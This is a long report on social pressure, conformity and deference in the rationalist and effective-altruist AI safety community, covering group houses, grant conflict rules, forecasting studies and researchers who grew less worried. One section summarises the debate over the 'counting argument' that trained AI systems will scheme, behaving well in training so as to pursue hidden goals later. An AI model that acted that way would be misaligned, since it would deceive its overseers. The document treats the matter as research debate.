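Brennan describes an extreme case of work and private life sharing a single circle at Leverage Research, a research organisation linked to the rationalists. Its researchers lived together to save money and mostly socialised and dated within the group. Leverage also handled their meals, transport and mail. According to Brennan, many got their work, therapy, friendships, romance and housing from Leverage, and some felt helpless in the wider world after they left. Leverage's poor reputation among other rationalists added to the isolation, because members had to defend or apologise for their work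 at parties and so went to fewer. Brennan regards Leverage as one of a handful of badly dysfunctional groups in a community that mostly works well, and some of Leverage's research teams stayed fairly normal.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation could have very different experiences, largely depending on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. If she is right, a researcher with savings and old friends outside AI could feel secure enough to dissent even if they lived with all their colleagues.

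People in the same circle may also react differently from one another, which the illustration leaves out. A partner may stay when friends don't, and friends may disagree about whether the dissenter did anything wrong. A household that drives out a dissenter may also lose a friend and a good colleague along with a tenant, which gives its members a reason to put up with the disagreement.

### How many contacts members have

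The 2019 EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire for effective altruists around the world, gives a rough measure of how closely they are connected. It asked respondents how many other effective altruists they knew well enough to ask for a personal favour. Of the 1,580 who answered, 26% knew none, 25% knew one or two, and 18% knew more than ten.

More engaged people had far more such contacts. At the highest of five levels of engagement, which includes staff of EA organisations and leaders of local groups, 60.7% had more than ten, compared with 13.7% at the next level and under 2% below that. Most people in the less engaged half had fewer than two, and their most common answer was none. Pressure from overlapping ties probably falls mainly on a small core, whose opinions on AI risk also have the most influence inside the community.

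The survey's organisers later dropped this question for lack of space. The 2024 survey instead asked what had most helped people to have a positive impact over the past year. Among highly engaged members, the most common answer was personal contact with other effective altruists, chosen by 60.9%, compared with 17.9% of less engaged members. This figure can't be compared with the 2019 one because "highly engaged" here covered the top two levels of engagement, but more engaged members were still more likely to cite personal contact.

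These surveys cover the whole movement, including people who work on global poverty or animal welfare and live far from California. They probably overstate how connected the average member is, because the most involved people are the most likely to respond. They also count only contacts inside the movement, so they don't distinguish someone with twelve friends in EA and thirty elsewhere from someone whose only friends are twelve people in EA. The first person is in little danger of losing everyone.

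### Two disputes about speaking out

Two disputes that became public in 2023, one about sexual misconduct and the other about pay and working conditions, suggest what people fear when they complain about others in a close network. Neither was about estimates of AI risk, so they are relevant to dissent only for the kinds of loss that people described.

Seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME that they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Many asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals, and said that a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs.

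In a San Francisco group house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists, a woman accused her former boyfriend, who helped run the house, of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him told the other residents and recommended that he step down. According to both women, the residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied the allegations. He said that his former girlfriend had raised them only after a messy breakup, and that his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. A mediator recommended that both leaders resign, explaining to TIME that others had accused the co-leader of trying to seize power. Only the man resigned.

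In another case, a woman said friends cut her off in similarly worded text messages after she accused a man of sexual coercion. The same mediator, who was dating the man at the time, had spoken to both of them and recommended what to do. The mediator told TIME that she had not considered this an official mediation. She also said she believed the women, denied defending the men, and admitted she had not handled the situations perfectly. TIME did not name the accused man or report a response from him.

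Julia Wise, who worked on community wellbeing at the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged reports of harassment but questioned whether the movement was responsible. Wise received about 20 complaints a year, some only about uncomfortable comments, and said it was hard to tell whether harassment was more common in the movement than in society at large. TIME's interviews can't settle that either, but they show that some people in the network kept quiet, or spoke only anonymously, because they expected to lose work or friends.

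The second dispute concerned Nonlinear, a small organisation that ran an incubator for new projects. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) reported on two former workers under the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled abroad with Nonlinear's core staff, and one of the founders paid for their housing, food and travel, plus about $1,000 a month, from his own money. Pace concluded that the two had depended on the founders socially and financially and had good reason to fear retaliation for speaking out. He had interviewed 10 to 15 people, and he warned readers that he had mostly looked for negative information.

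Pace began to investigate because two of Nonlinear's staff had asked to visit a shared office he managed for rationalists and effective altruists. He vetted visitors by asking people he trusted about them, and one of those people passed on a complaint from former employees who did not want to come forward. Pace let the visit go ahead because he reasonably thought that anyone could abuse a system that banned people over vague, anonymous reports. But the episode shows how much a private word from an acquaintance can matter when someone wants a desk, a job or a grant.

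Nonlinear replied that the account was false and misleading. In *Nonlinear’s Evidence* (2023), its staff wrote that Alice had lived and worked apart from them for two of her four months, and that she had said her business brought in about $3,000 a month. They also wrote that Chloe's boyfriend had stayed with the group for two of her five months, and that Nonlinear had paid for his rent and groceries. They denied threatening Alice's career for telling the truth. They said a founder had asked Alice to stop spreading damaging falsehoods and warned that otherwise the founder would have to give her own side, which would end Alice's career.

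Whether that was a threat or a fair warning depends on whether Alice's claims were true, which the two sides still dispute. But both sides assumed that one person's story, passed around a small network, could end someone's career. Nonlinear's staff said that false rumours had damaged their own reputation too, and that people who heard the rumours shunned them and disinvited them from events. Overlapping ties can make an accusation very damaging for both the accuser and the accused, sometimes before anyone has checked it.

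### The case for living and working together

Defenders of overlapping ties think these harms are real but smaller than the benefits. People who care about the same unusual things tend to like each other, and most of those who share homes and jobs in this community chose to. Friends who work together often trust each other more and find the work more motivating. Defenders also point out that medieval villagers farmed, worshipped and drank with the same few people, and that the modern separation of work from private life is historically unusual. Any serious attempt to impose that separation would discourage friendships and relationships that hurt nobody.

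The comparison with a village also weakens the defence, because a villager who fell out with the neighbours had few other people to turn to. But the community's support can be substantial. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalists and moved into Benton House. He told Brennan that living there improved his mood and gave him a sense of purpose. He later worked as a programmer and donated to AI safety and global health charities. Without the community, a person in his position might have had no job or close friends to lose.

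A researcher may find it easier to admit doubts about AI risk to a trusted housemate than to a manager they barely know. Overlap between people's social and professional lives could therefore make them more willing to disagree in private even if it makes them less willing to do so in public, and outsiders would see only the effect in public.

Friendships often survive a change in someone's commitment. *Community builders should focus more on supporting friendships within their group* reports that its writer was still friends with many members of a local EA group who had not attended for months or years. Drifting away from meetings is milder than publicly attacking the group's beliefs, though, so friends may react to it more kindly.

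Members may also overestimate what they would lose. One freelancer in London, whose partners, friends and clients were mostly effective altruists, felt locked in. Nobody had rejected the freelancer, but expecting rejection made it hard to think clearly about whether the movement's ideas were right. The feeling eased after a coach pointed out that these friendships now went deeper than a shared interest in EA, and the freelancer realised that most of the friends would stay friends through a disagreement.

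Brennan advises members to limit their exposure while keeping the benefits, by keeping their work, housing and therapy separate, belonging to more than one social group, and having several friends who aren't rationalists. This is easier for people who already have money and connections than for a newcomer who can only afford a room in a shared house.

### Rules for funding friends

Grantmakers can't easily avoid people they know, so funders have written rules about when to disclose a relationship and when to withdraw from a decision (recusal). Wise, in *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), explains that ordinary workplace rules cover cases such as hiring a brother's company, but not situations where everyone in a grantmaker's social circle sees the grantmaker as a source of money for themselves and their friends.

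Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a response, which may be to tell the other decision-makers about the relationship, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the investigator withdraw completely. Coefficient Giving generally discourages staff from joining the boards of organisations it funds, as Karnofsky joined OpenAI's in 2017, but allows it under certain conditions.

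Recusal is harder for smaller funds. *Request for Feedback* (2020) set out draft rules for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things. A fund member would have to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative, a current partner, or a partner from the past year. A member could vote on an application from a housemate or very close friend as long as the fund disclosed the connection. Ordinary friendship would require neither withdrawal nor disclosure.

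Some readers thought this too lax and argued that a conflicted member could tell colleagues what they knew and leave the vote to them. The draft's author replied that the fund was small and part-time, and that often only one or two members understood a project well enough to judge it. If those members withdrew, the author said, good projects would go unfunded or the others would take the absent member's word. This is a real difficulty in a specialised field, but it also means that a safety researcher's housemate may decide on their grant. EA Funds, which runs the fund, later adopted interim rules under which members would also withdraw by default from cases involving close friends and housemates, with exceptions when nobody else could judge the application.

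Wise also recommends that grantmakers not date people they have funded, and that if a partner applies for a grant, they tell the partner that someone else will decide. This is meant to keep anyone from starting or staying in a relationship for the sake of funding. To protect privacy, a grantmaker could declare a conflict of interest without explaining it.

Most of these rules guard against favouritism, but a dissenter is more likely to worry about a grudge. Coefficient Giving's list of relationships does not include personal enemies, although a catch-all for "any other interests" could cover them. The 2020 draft went further and encouraged fund members to consider disclosing a history of conflict with an applicant, or with a group the applicant seemed to belong to. Wise's list of relationships to think about also includes people a grantmaker has argued with a lot online, a description that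 fits many people who have publicly changed their minds about AI risk.

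## How social pressure can shift stated estimates

Social pressure can change the estimate of AI risk that a newcomer gives while still deciding what to believe, before they have disagreed with anyone and even if nobody means to punish them. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that this happens in the AI safety community. He took AI risk seriously and put the chance of doom at about 10%, but much higher figures, such as 80% by 2070, made him uneasy.

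### Sempere's argument

People who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous, and Sempere doubted that good arguments were the only reason. He suspected that the movement's local leaders equated arguments for high risk with rationality, which gave people a strong incentive to find those arguments convincing. He also thought that leaving their normal surroundings makes people more open to many kinds of unusual beliefs, true or false.

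Sempere was drawing partly on his involvement in a rationality camp for young people. He was alarmed by how pliable people became when they spent long periods away from their ordinary lives. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised the camp until 2019. Sempere quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR and accused it of trying to make workshop participants afraid of AI risk, usually while hiding that aim. An instructor replied that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had tried to reduce such problems. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, said he had attended two CFAR workshops and found neither dishonest, though he had heard conflicting stories about CFAR's early years.

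Sempere also thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years building the case for AI risk, while no community had put as much work into the case against it, because people who find the case absurd usually move on to something else. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith outnumber full-time critics and have an answer ready for most objections. The forecaster admitted that defenders of evolution had similar collections of answers to creationist arguments, so having them doesn't make a group wrong. But a group with such a collection can win nearly all its arguments even if it is wrong.

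An invented example shows how this could mislead people who argue fairly. Ten newcomers each raise a different objection, any one of which would seriously weaken the case for high risk if it were sound. An experienced member answers each objection with a 90% chance of being correct, and every newcomer reasonably gives way. If the answers are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. Nobody notices this, because each newcomer hears only one answer and the experienced member remembers winning all ten arguments.

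Sempere's last social complaint was that people accept some rebuttals because of who made them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated AI risk by splitting it into steps that would all have to happen and multiplying their probabilities. This method tends to produce lower figures, since six steps with an 80% chance each come to 26%. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the method was biased. Sempere felt pressure to treat that as settled, but he would rather have given some weight to both Carlsmith's approach and Soares's criticism. For example, someone who gave equal weight to 26% and a rival estimate of 80% would say 53%, but would say 80% if they treated the criticism as settled.

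He acknowledged that his essay was largely a reaction to ideas he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held in that form. He also worried that if he distrusted the community's arguments because of where they came from, he might no longer be able to learn from them.

### The replies

Bensinger agreed that some social pressure existed but thought that people outside the community faced more pressure in the opposite direction. The idea that AI might kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and he had found it hard to take seriously until he had peers to discuss it with. On this view, someone who raises their estimate after moving to Berkeley may be doing so more because they have escaped the outside pressure than because they have given in to the community's. Bensinger acknowledged that this was only his own story, and said that if Sempere felt pressured, he was probably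 right about his own experience.

He was less impressed by the point about lopsided effort. People had argued about AI risk for a long time, and even if the worried side worked ten times as hard, that would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Anyone can also judge the existing arguments for themselves. This is a fair reply to the claim that an important objection has gone unnoticed, but it is weaker against the worry that critics have noticed the right objections and lacked the time or funding to develop them.

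Bensinger and Sempere disagreed less about Soares than it first appeared. Bensinger found Soares's arguments convincing, but he thought "debunked" was too strong a word and that nobody should assume in advance that AI risk does or doesn't depend on a long chain of steps. He said that if people around Sempere were treating the question as closed, Sempere deserved credit for resisting them.

An employee of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, commented in a personal capacity that they had found the arguments of well-informed, very worried people fairly persuasive and reached a middling-high estimate. They then lowered it to near 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. They called this deferring "at a discount". If many people already do this, the pressure in Berkeley may distort estimates elsewhere less than Sempere feared.

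### The arithmetic of deference

Deferring to other people is often sensible. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved that if perfectly rational people have the same starting beliefs and their estimates are common knowledge among them, those estimates must be identical. Real people rarely share the same starting beliefs, though, and their honest estimates are hard to make common knowledge. This is impossible when people hide what they think, and it can fail even when everyone is sincere.

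Suppose a newcomer's own reading suggests a 2% chance of catastrophe, while respected peers say 40%. The newcomer gives the peers' figure a weight of 0.3 and their own a weight of 0.7:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%

The newcomer sincerely believes the 13.4% estimate, so this is not preference falsification, but the figure misleads listeners who count it as an independent judgment. Suppose that in a community of 15, five people each reached 40% independently, and ten newcomers each reached 2% and then adjusted to 13.4%. Their independent estimates average about 15%, but their stated estimates average about 22%. The lowest stated estimate is 13.4%, so a visitor would not guess that two-thirds of the members had independently put the risk at 2%.

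The next newcomer with a private 2% who defers to that 22% average will say 8.1%, but would have said 5.8% if they had known the members' own impressions. A person can also count the same opinion twice on their own. If the original newcomer forgets where 13.4% came from and repeats the adjustment a year later with the same peers, their estimate rises to 21.4%, and doing so again the following year raises it to 27%. That is a thirteenfold increase since they first did the reading, without any new arguments.

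Full deference would also be mutual. If the peers gave the newcomer's 2% a weight of 0.3, they would lower their estimate from 40% to 28.6%. They may have good reason not to, since they probably know more about the subject. But if only junior members adjust, the community's estimates will drift towards whatever its senior members first thought.

The 80,000 Hours employee noticed that if listeners always discount high estimates, speakers who want to influence them have a reason to exaggerate. A speaker who believes the risk is 20% and wants the newcomer to believe it too would have to say 62%. Another commenter agreed that this incentive could exist but saw no sign that people were acting on it.

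The simplest remedy is to state both the independent impression and the adjusted estimate, as Geoffrey Hinton did. Listeners can then average the impressions without counting anyone's view twice.

### Studies of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying the AI safety field in 2022. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined the community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They sketch a typical path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends their free time reading safety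 research on the community's forums. By then, the same people have shaped the student's reading, career and beliefs about AI.

In an interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits came mainly from a few disciplines, including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and that many had read the same few books. Ahmed also said that researchers posted work on forums without peer review, and that others quickly built on it because the subject felt urgent.

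A community like this could spread estimates very efficiently, whether they are correct or mistaken. Most scientific fields also have their own textbooks, jargon and career paths. Ahmed, a critic of the field, said in the interview that institutions had fallen for hype about AI. The research identifies ways conformity could influence estimates, but it doesn't establish how much of anyone's p(doom) comes from them.

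Outside checks can help a close-knit field catch its mistakes, but AI safety may have few of them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim, though nine openly discussed uncertainty or remaining risks. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the papers were technical and had little to do with the probability of extinction.

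Some people inside the field share the concern about independent thinking. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a report for the research organisation FAR AI, draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, nine interviewees said it had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, especially those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Eight called it too insular. Four said that members did not think enough for themselves, and one of these, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship" towards a few leading thinkers. Ole Jorgensen thought that many people were deferring without realising it, as the newcomer does after forgetting where the 13.4% figure came from.

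McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other 13 did not necessarily disagree with those four. The sample was also unrepresentative. It favoured senior people and a range of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised MIRI.

McLean also found more opposition to the standard views in the interviews than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the usual story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Several interviewees, speaking under their own names, attacked the movement's most famous figures. Established researchers can evidently do this, but a student hoping for a first grant may feel less free to.

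### The forecasters who barely moved

If people raise their estimates because of good arguments, then sceptics who hear those arguments at length should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in April and May 2023, when it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

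For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
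| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate.

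This stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that scholars who work with their intellectual opponents rarely abandon their original theory. When these scholars were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The result makes it harder to believe that the arguments alone convince most thoughtful people who hear them. If people who move to Berkeley change their minds much more than the sceptics did, something besides the arguments is probably involved, such as pressure, longer exposure or a greater willingness to be convinced. But the project deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, and many had already thought about the question. A curious 22-year-old with no firm opinion might respond very differently to the same 80 hours.

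It was also a weak test of social pressure. Participants met online and did not have to change their friends, home or job to take part, so a sceptic who stayed at 0.1% lost nothing by doing so.

One finding does suggest that peers matter. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a trusted person's change of mind suggests that surprising new evidence has appeared. The reason could instead be that people follow their social circle, and the researchers left it to future work to separate the two explanations.

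### Pressure to give lower numbers

Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may also understate their view, especially to people outside the community. David Krueger, one of the researchers McLean interviewed, thought that people in AI safety were too scared to use phrases like "AI might take over", even though such phrases communicate the danger clearly. Four other interviewees complained that some people in the movement sounded too extreme or strange. A member who hears that complaint from respected colleagues has a reason to give a lower estimate in public than the one they hold.

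Low figures can also be conventional. A commenter on Sempere's essay noticed how often people say 5% and suspected that many of them mean only that they can't rule catastrophe out. The commenter asked why hardly anyone says 0.1%, given how uncertain the subject is. Saying 5% sounds neither complacent nor alarming, so people who say it could privately believe the risk is higher or lower.

The evidence for understatement is weaker than the evidence for pressure inside the community. Krueger was talking about language and gave no numbers, and Jacob Coxon named nobody in his claim about frightened executives. Both kinds of pressure can also affect the same person. A researcher who privately believes the risk is 20% might say 30% at a dinner in Berkeley and 10% to a government minister. Averaging the two statements would give the right answer here, but the two distortions may not be the same size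 in other cases.

Some effective altruists think their movement has almost the opposite problem from conformity. One argued on its forum in 2025 that when members go wrong, it is usually by being too contrarian. This member compared expert opinion to the stock market, which is often wrong but very hard to beat, and advised people to test their ideas in academic journals. Another member replied that most of the best-published researchers on global catastrophic risks already had some connection to the movement. The first member answered that these researchers' papers generally take a probability of very advanced AI from a survey or forecast without examining the technical reasons for it.

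Members of a group can defy outside opinion while conforming to one another. Someone who tells an economist that AI may soon end the world is defying expert opinion, but their housemates in Berkeley will probably approve. Disagreeing with the people they live and work with would be a clearer sign of independence. McLean's interviewees were divided, which is some evidence that members do disagree with their peers, at least once their careers are secure.

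### Separating conformity from selection and persuasion

High estimates inside the community could come from conformity, from good arguments, or from selection, in which worried people join and unworried people stay away or leave. Selection alone can raise the average considerably. Suppose 100 people hear about AI risk, and 20 of them think the chance of catastrophe is 30% while the other 80 think it is 1%. Their average is 6.8%. If half of the worried people join the community and only one in 20 of the others do, it gains ten members who say 30% and four who say 1%, and their average is about 22%. The deferring community of 15 had the same average, but nobody in this one has changed their estimate.

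A single survey can't distinguish these communities. Field's survey, which linked worry to familiarity with safety concepts, had the same limitation. Researchers would need to follow individuals over time and vary what those people see.

| Possible measurement | If selection explains the high estimates | If good arguments do | If conformity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before and after joining | High from the start | Rise after joining | Rise after joining |
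| Signed and anonymous answers | Match | Match | Signed answers are closer to the local norm, if people are hiding their views |
| The same rebuttal with and without a famous author's name | Equally convincing | Equally convincing | More convincing with the name |
| Estimates after moving away | Stay high | Stay high | Drift back down |

None of these measurements is decisive alone. Anonymous answers would show when people are hiding their views but not when they sincerely defer to others, so a survey should also ask what each person would think if they ignored everyone else's opinion. It can also be reasonable to trust a view more because a famous person holds it, if that person has a good record.

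Asking people specifically why they changed their minds would help distinguish persuasion from social pressure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that those who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and less in their values. Someone persuaded by arguments should therefore be able to name a forecast or causal belief that changed. Someone who can't may have absorbed the number from friends. This is only a rough check because, as Koçak and colleagues warn, the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning that led to their opinion.

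A training programme with more good applicants than places could provide a better comparison. Its organisers could record every applicant's estimate before making offers, choose by lottery among those they rated about equally, and ask everyone again a year later. If the unsuccessful applicants got the same reading list, a larger rise in estimates among those admitted would have to come from something besides the reading, such as conversation, new experience or the wish to fit in. The organisers would need to include dropouts in the follow-up, since people who found the arguments unconvincing would probably leave first.

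## Safety researchers who became less worried

Members of the AI safety community who publicly lower their estimates of AI risk should be among the first to suffer if the community punishes doubt. Several have done this on the community's own forums, where the replies and votes are still visible. They mostly received argument and a fair amount of thanks, and one sceptical essay won $50,000 from the field's largest funder. People were angrier when a change of view was tied to someone's decision to start a company.

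### Jaime Sevilla's growing scepticism

Jaime Sevilla co-founded Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, to get more evidence about AI and its risks. In April 2025 he wrote on the EA Forum that he had become more sceptical of the risk "as I learned more and the situation unfolded". He now supported faster AI development on balance, so people could benefit sooner. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he still worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands or leave people with less and less influence.

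Sevilla did not give an earlier and a later p(doom), so it is hard to tell how far his views moved. He said he had tried to be open about changing his mind, but did so often and found it time-consuming to announce every update. He also stressed that Epoch's staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still use its work. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid and dangerous AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's research.

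The reaction is hard to interpret because Sevilla was writing in a discussion about three Epoch employees who had just left to found Mechanize. One member, thinking he had joined the new company, accused him of supporting it for selfish reasons, then retracted the comment after learning that he was staying at Epoch.

Sevilla himself used the word "selfishly". He had written on X that he wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit from AI, and that whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20 might matter a great deal to his older relatives. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years even if that cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold. He added that he did not think anyone faced such a choice.

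Some members were disappointed, since effective altruists are supposed to care about everyone's welfare impartially. Jeff Kaufman, another member, replied that few of them take this to mean they should care about strangers as much as the people they love. Someone else thought nobody would have complained about Sevilla loving his family if he had been worried about AI. Many safety advocates say they want to protect their children. But as one reply pointed out, preventing a catastrophe helps other people's children too, whereas hurrying AI development for the sake of elderly relatives could put everyone else at more risk.

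Sevilla said he was frustrated at being expected to pretend that he didn't put those closest to him first. One reader thanked him for being open about his motives, and another said they seemed to be growing sceptical in the same way. A third called him "woefully miscalibrated" about how to help the people he loved, then asked him to say more about why he thought a violent takeover was unlikely.

One member also asked whether an organisation whose views change should return unspent donations, but did not claim that Epoch owed anyone money. Another replied by asking whether 80,000 Hours should then refund its donors for deciding to focus on AI. If an organisation owes its donors money when it changes direction, that should apply whether it has become more worried about AI or less.

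### Matthew Barnett's case against slowing AI

Matthew Barnett, one of the three who left Epoch, had argued against slowing AI for well over a year before Mechanize existed, so readers' reactions from that period can't have been about the company. In April 2024, he set out the main reasons for his optimism in his running thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020).

He doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to seize power by surprise. He expected AIs with goals of their own to ask for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, much as genetically engineered humans might. He also thought alignment would probably be fairly easy. GPT-4 already seemed more ethical to him than many people, and judging an action is usually easier than coming up with one. He therefore thought people could align a system slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help align a smarter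 one, and so on.

His other reasons had less to do with technical safety. He expected society to regulate AI too heavily even without pressure from effective altruists, and saw no impartial reason to put human values above those of conscious AIs. He also gave considerable weight to people alive today, whose lives AI might lengthen, but said he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points.

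The post reached a score of +134. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with parts of it, thanked Barnett for keeping these views in the discussion and said that EA circles underrated how plausible they were. Ryan Greenblatt also thanked him but criticized the idea of using each AI system to help align the next. If it worked, he argued, a chain of intermediate models should allow the much weaker GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4. Researchers had tried such chains, and Greenblatt said they helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers.

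In an earlier, more provocative post from February 2024, Barnett asked why so few effective altruists had explored the case for speeding AI up, given that some versions of utilitarianism would welcome a huge population of conscious AIs. The post scored +75. One commenter replied that the changes AI brings would probably be irreversible, so a slightly better chance of a very good future was worth far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Another said that few effective altruists were that kind of utilitarian, and asked whether Barnett had put the question to any who were.

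He also received invitations and praise on the forum. He was among those who agreed to join a debate there about pausing AI, as was Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. Another member, JWS, named him one of the forum's posters of the year in a list of informal awards in *JWS's Shortform*.

Barnett says his views have changed over time, but he thinks one critic overestimated how much. He wrote on the forum that he put the chance of all intelligent life dying out this century at about 1%. This differs from the usual p(doom) because AIs that replaced humanity would presumably count as intelligent life.

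Barnett kept posting on the forum after he started the company. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he accepted that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. The first delay reduces the risk 100 times as much per year as the second, which leaves a wide range of cases in which people could accept his method and still want a pause. The post scored +64. In late 2025, another member had shared *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) on the forum because they liked it.

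Barnett describes the community as harsher than these scores suggest. He has written that slowing AI has become a "sacred" value for many effective altruists and that disagreeing about it often triggers a strong backlash. But his example was an insult he received for co-founding an AI company, which is weaker evidence of what happens to people who only share his opinions.

### Alex Turner and the counting argument

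Alex Turner wrote two papers on why AI systems might tend to seek power, which helped build part of the case he later attacked. He has since said that he misdirected thousands of hours into such theorems because of a confused idea about how AI training works. In 2024, he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had become more optimistic after rejecting several standard arguments.

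He mainly criticized the "counting argument" for expecting scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. Possible schemers therefore outnumber possible non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

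Turner replied that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 problems, each adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, so an astronomical number of possible rules give the right answer to all 992 and wrong answers to nearly all the others. Someone counting rules would predict that the network learned one of those, but it learned to add numbers it had never seen. We can therefore infer very little about what training will produce from the number of possible bad outcomes.

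Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed that counting rules in this way was invalid but said he had never argued like that. He said his own argument counted the possible settings of a network's internal parameters, or possible programs. Turner answered that nobody understood those settings well enough to count them usefully. Turner also said he had not shown alignment to be easy. His claim covered models trained mainly to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. He still worried about misuse by states, the centralisation of power, and people deliberately turning AI into autonomous agents.

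The replies on LessWrong were technical and mostly friendly. One reader thanked Turner for a "public service" and agreed that such models probably wouldn't scheme. Another accepted the point but still put the chance that they would at about 5%. Turner agreed that training AIs for a very long time to achieve results in complex environments could be a very bad idea. The audio version of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* appeared in a feed that takes only posts the site has curated or that have at least 125 points.

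Later that year Turner stopped using LessWrong as his main outlet. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, he wrote that the site and parts of the rationalist community fell short of his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He planned to cross-post his work there but mostly not to read the comments.

The record doesn't really suggest that Turner was driven out for his scepticism. He did object to how loosely rationalists use analogies when they argue about AI, but his later comments on his LessWrong profile page focus on how the community treats people who complain about others' conduct, which has little to do with p(doom). In *No77e's Shortform*, the forum user No77e also pointed out that the pseudonymous writer janus, whose ideas about good reasoning clash with Turner's, had stopped posting directly on LessWrong around the same time. Turner and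 janus each seemed to think the site was full of people like the other.

His scepticism did not keep him from working on alignment. He was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, when he resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. He was unemployed when he explained the decision in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, but he had left over military uses of AI rather than his scepticism.

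### Other people who stopped believing

Roko, an early follower of Yudkowsky's ideas, declared in March 2025 that the movement was wrong about all its core claims. One of them was that AIs would probably have alien minds. Roko replied that today's leading systems are not very alien because they are models of human language. *Roko on AI risk* (2025) shared the statement with readers of the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where a former believer's testimony is more striking than another outsider's doubts.

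*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how its writer read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out and adopted its picture of AI "almost by default". The writer saw superintelligent AI as the most serious threat to humanity for years, until the physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed their mind. This is one person's memory, but it fits the suspicion that some members of the community absorb their estimates of the risk without examining them much.

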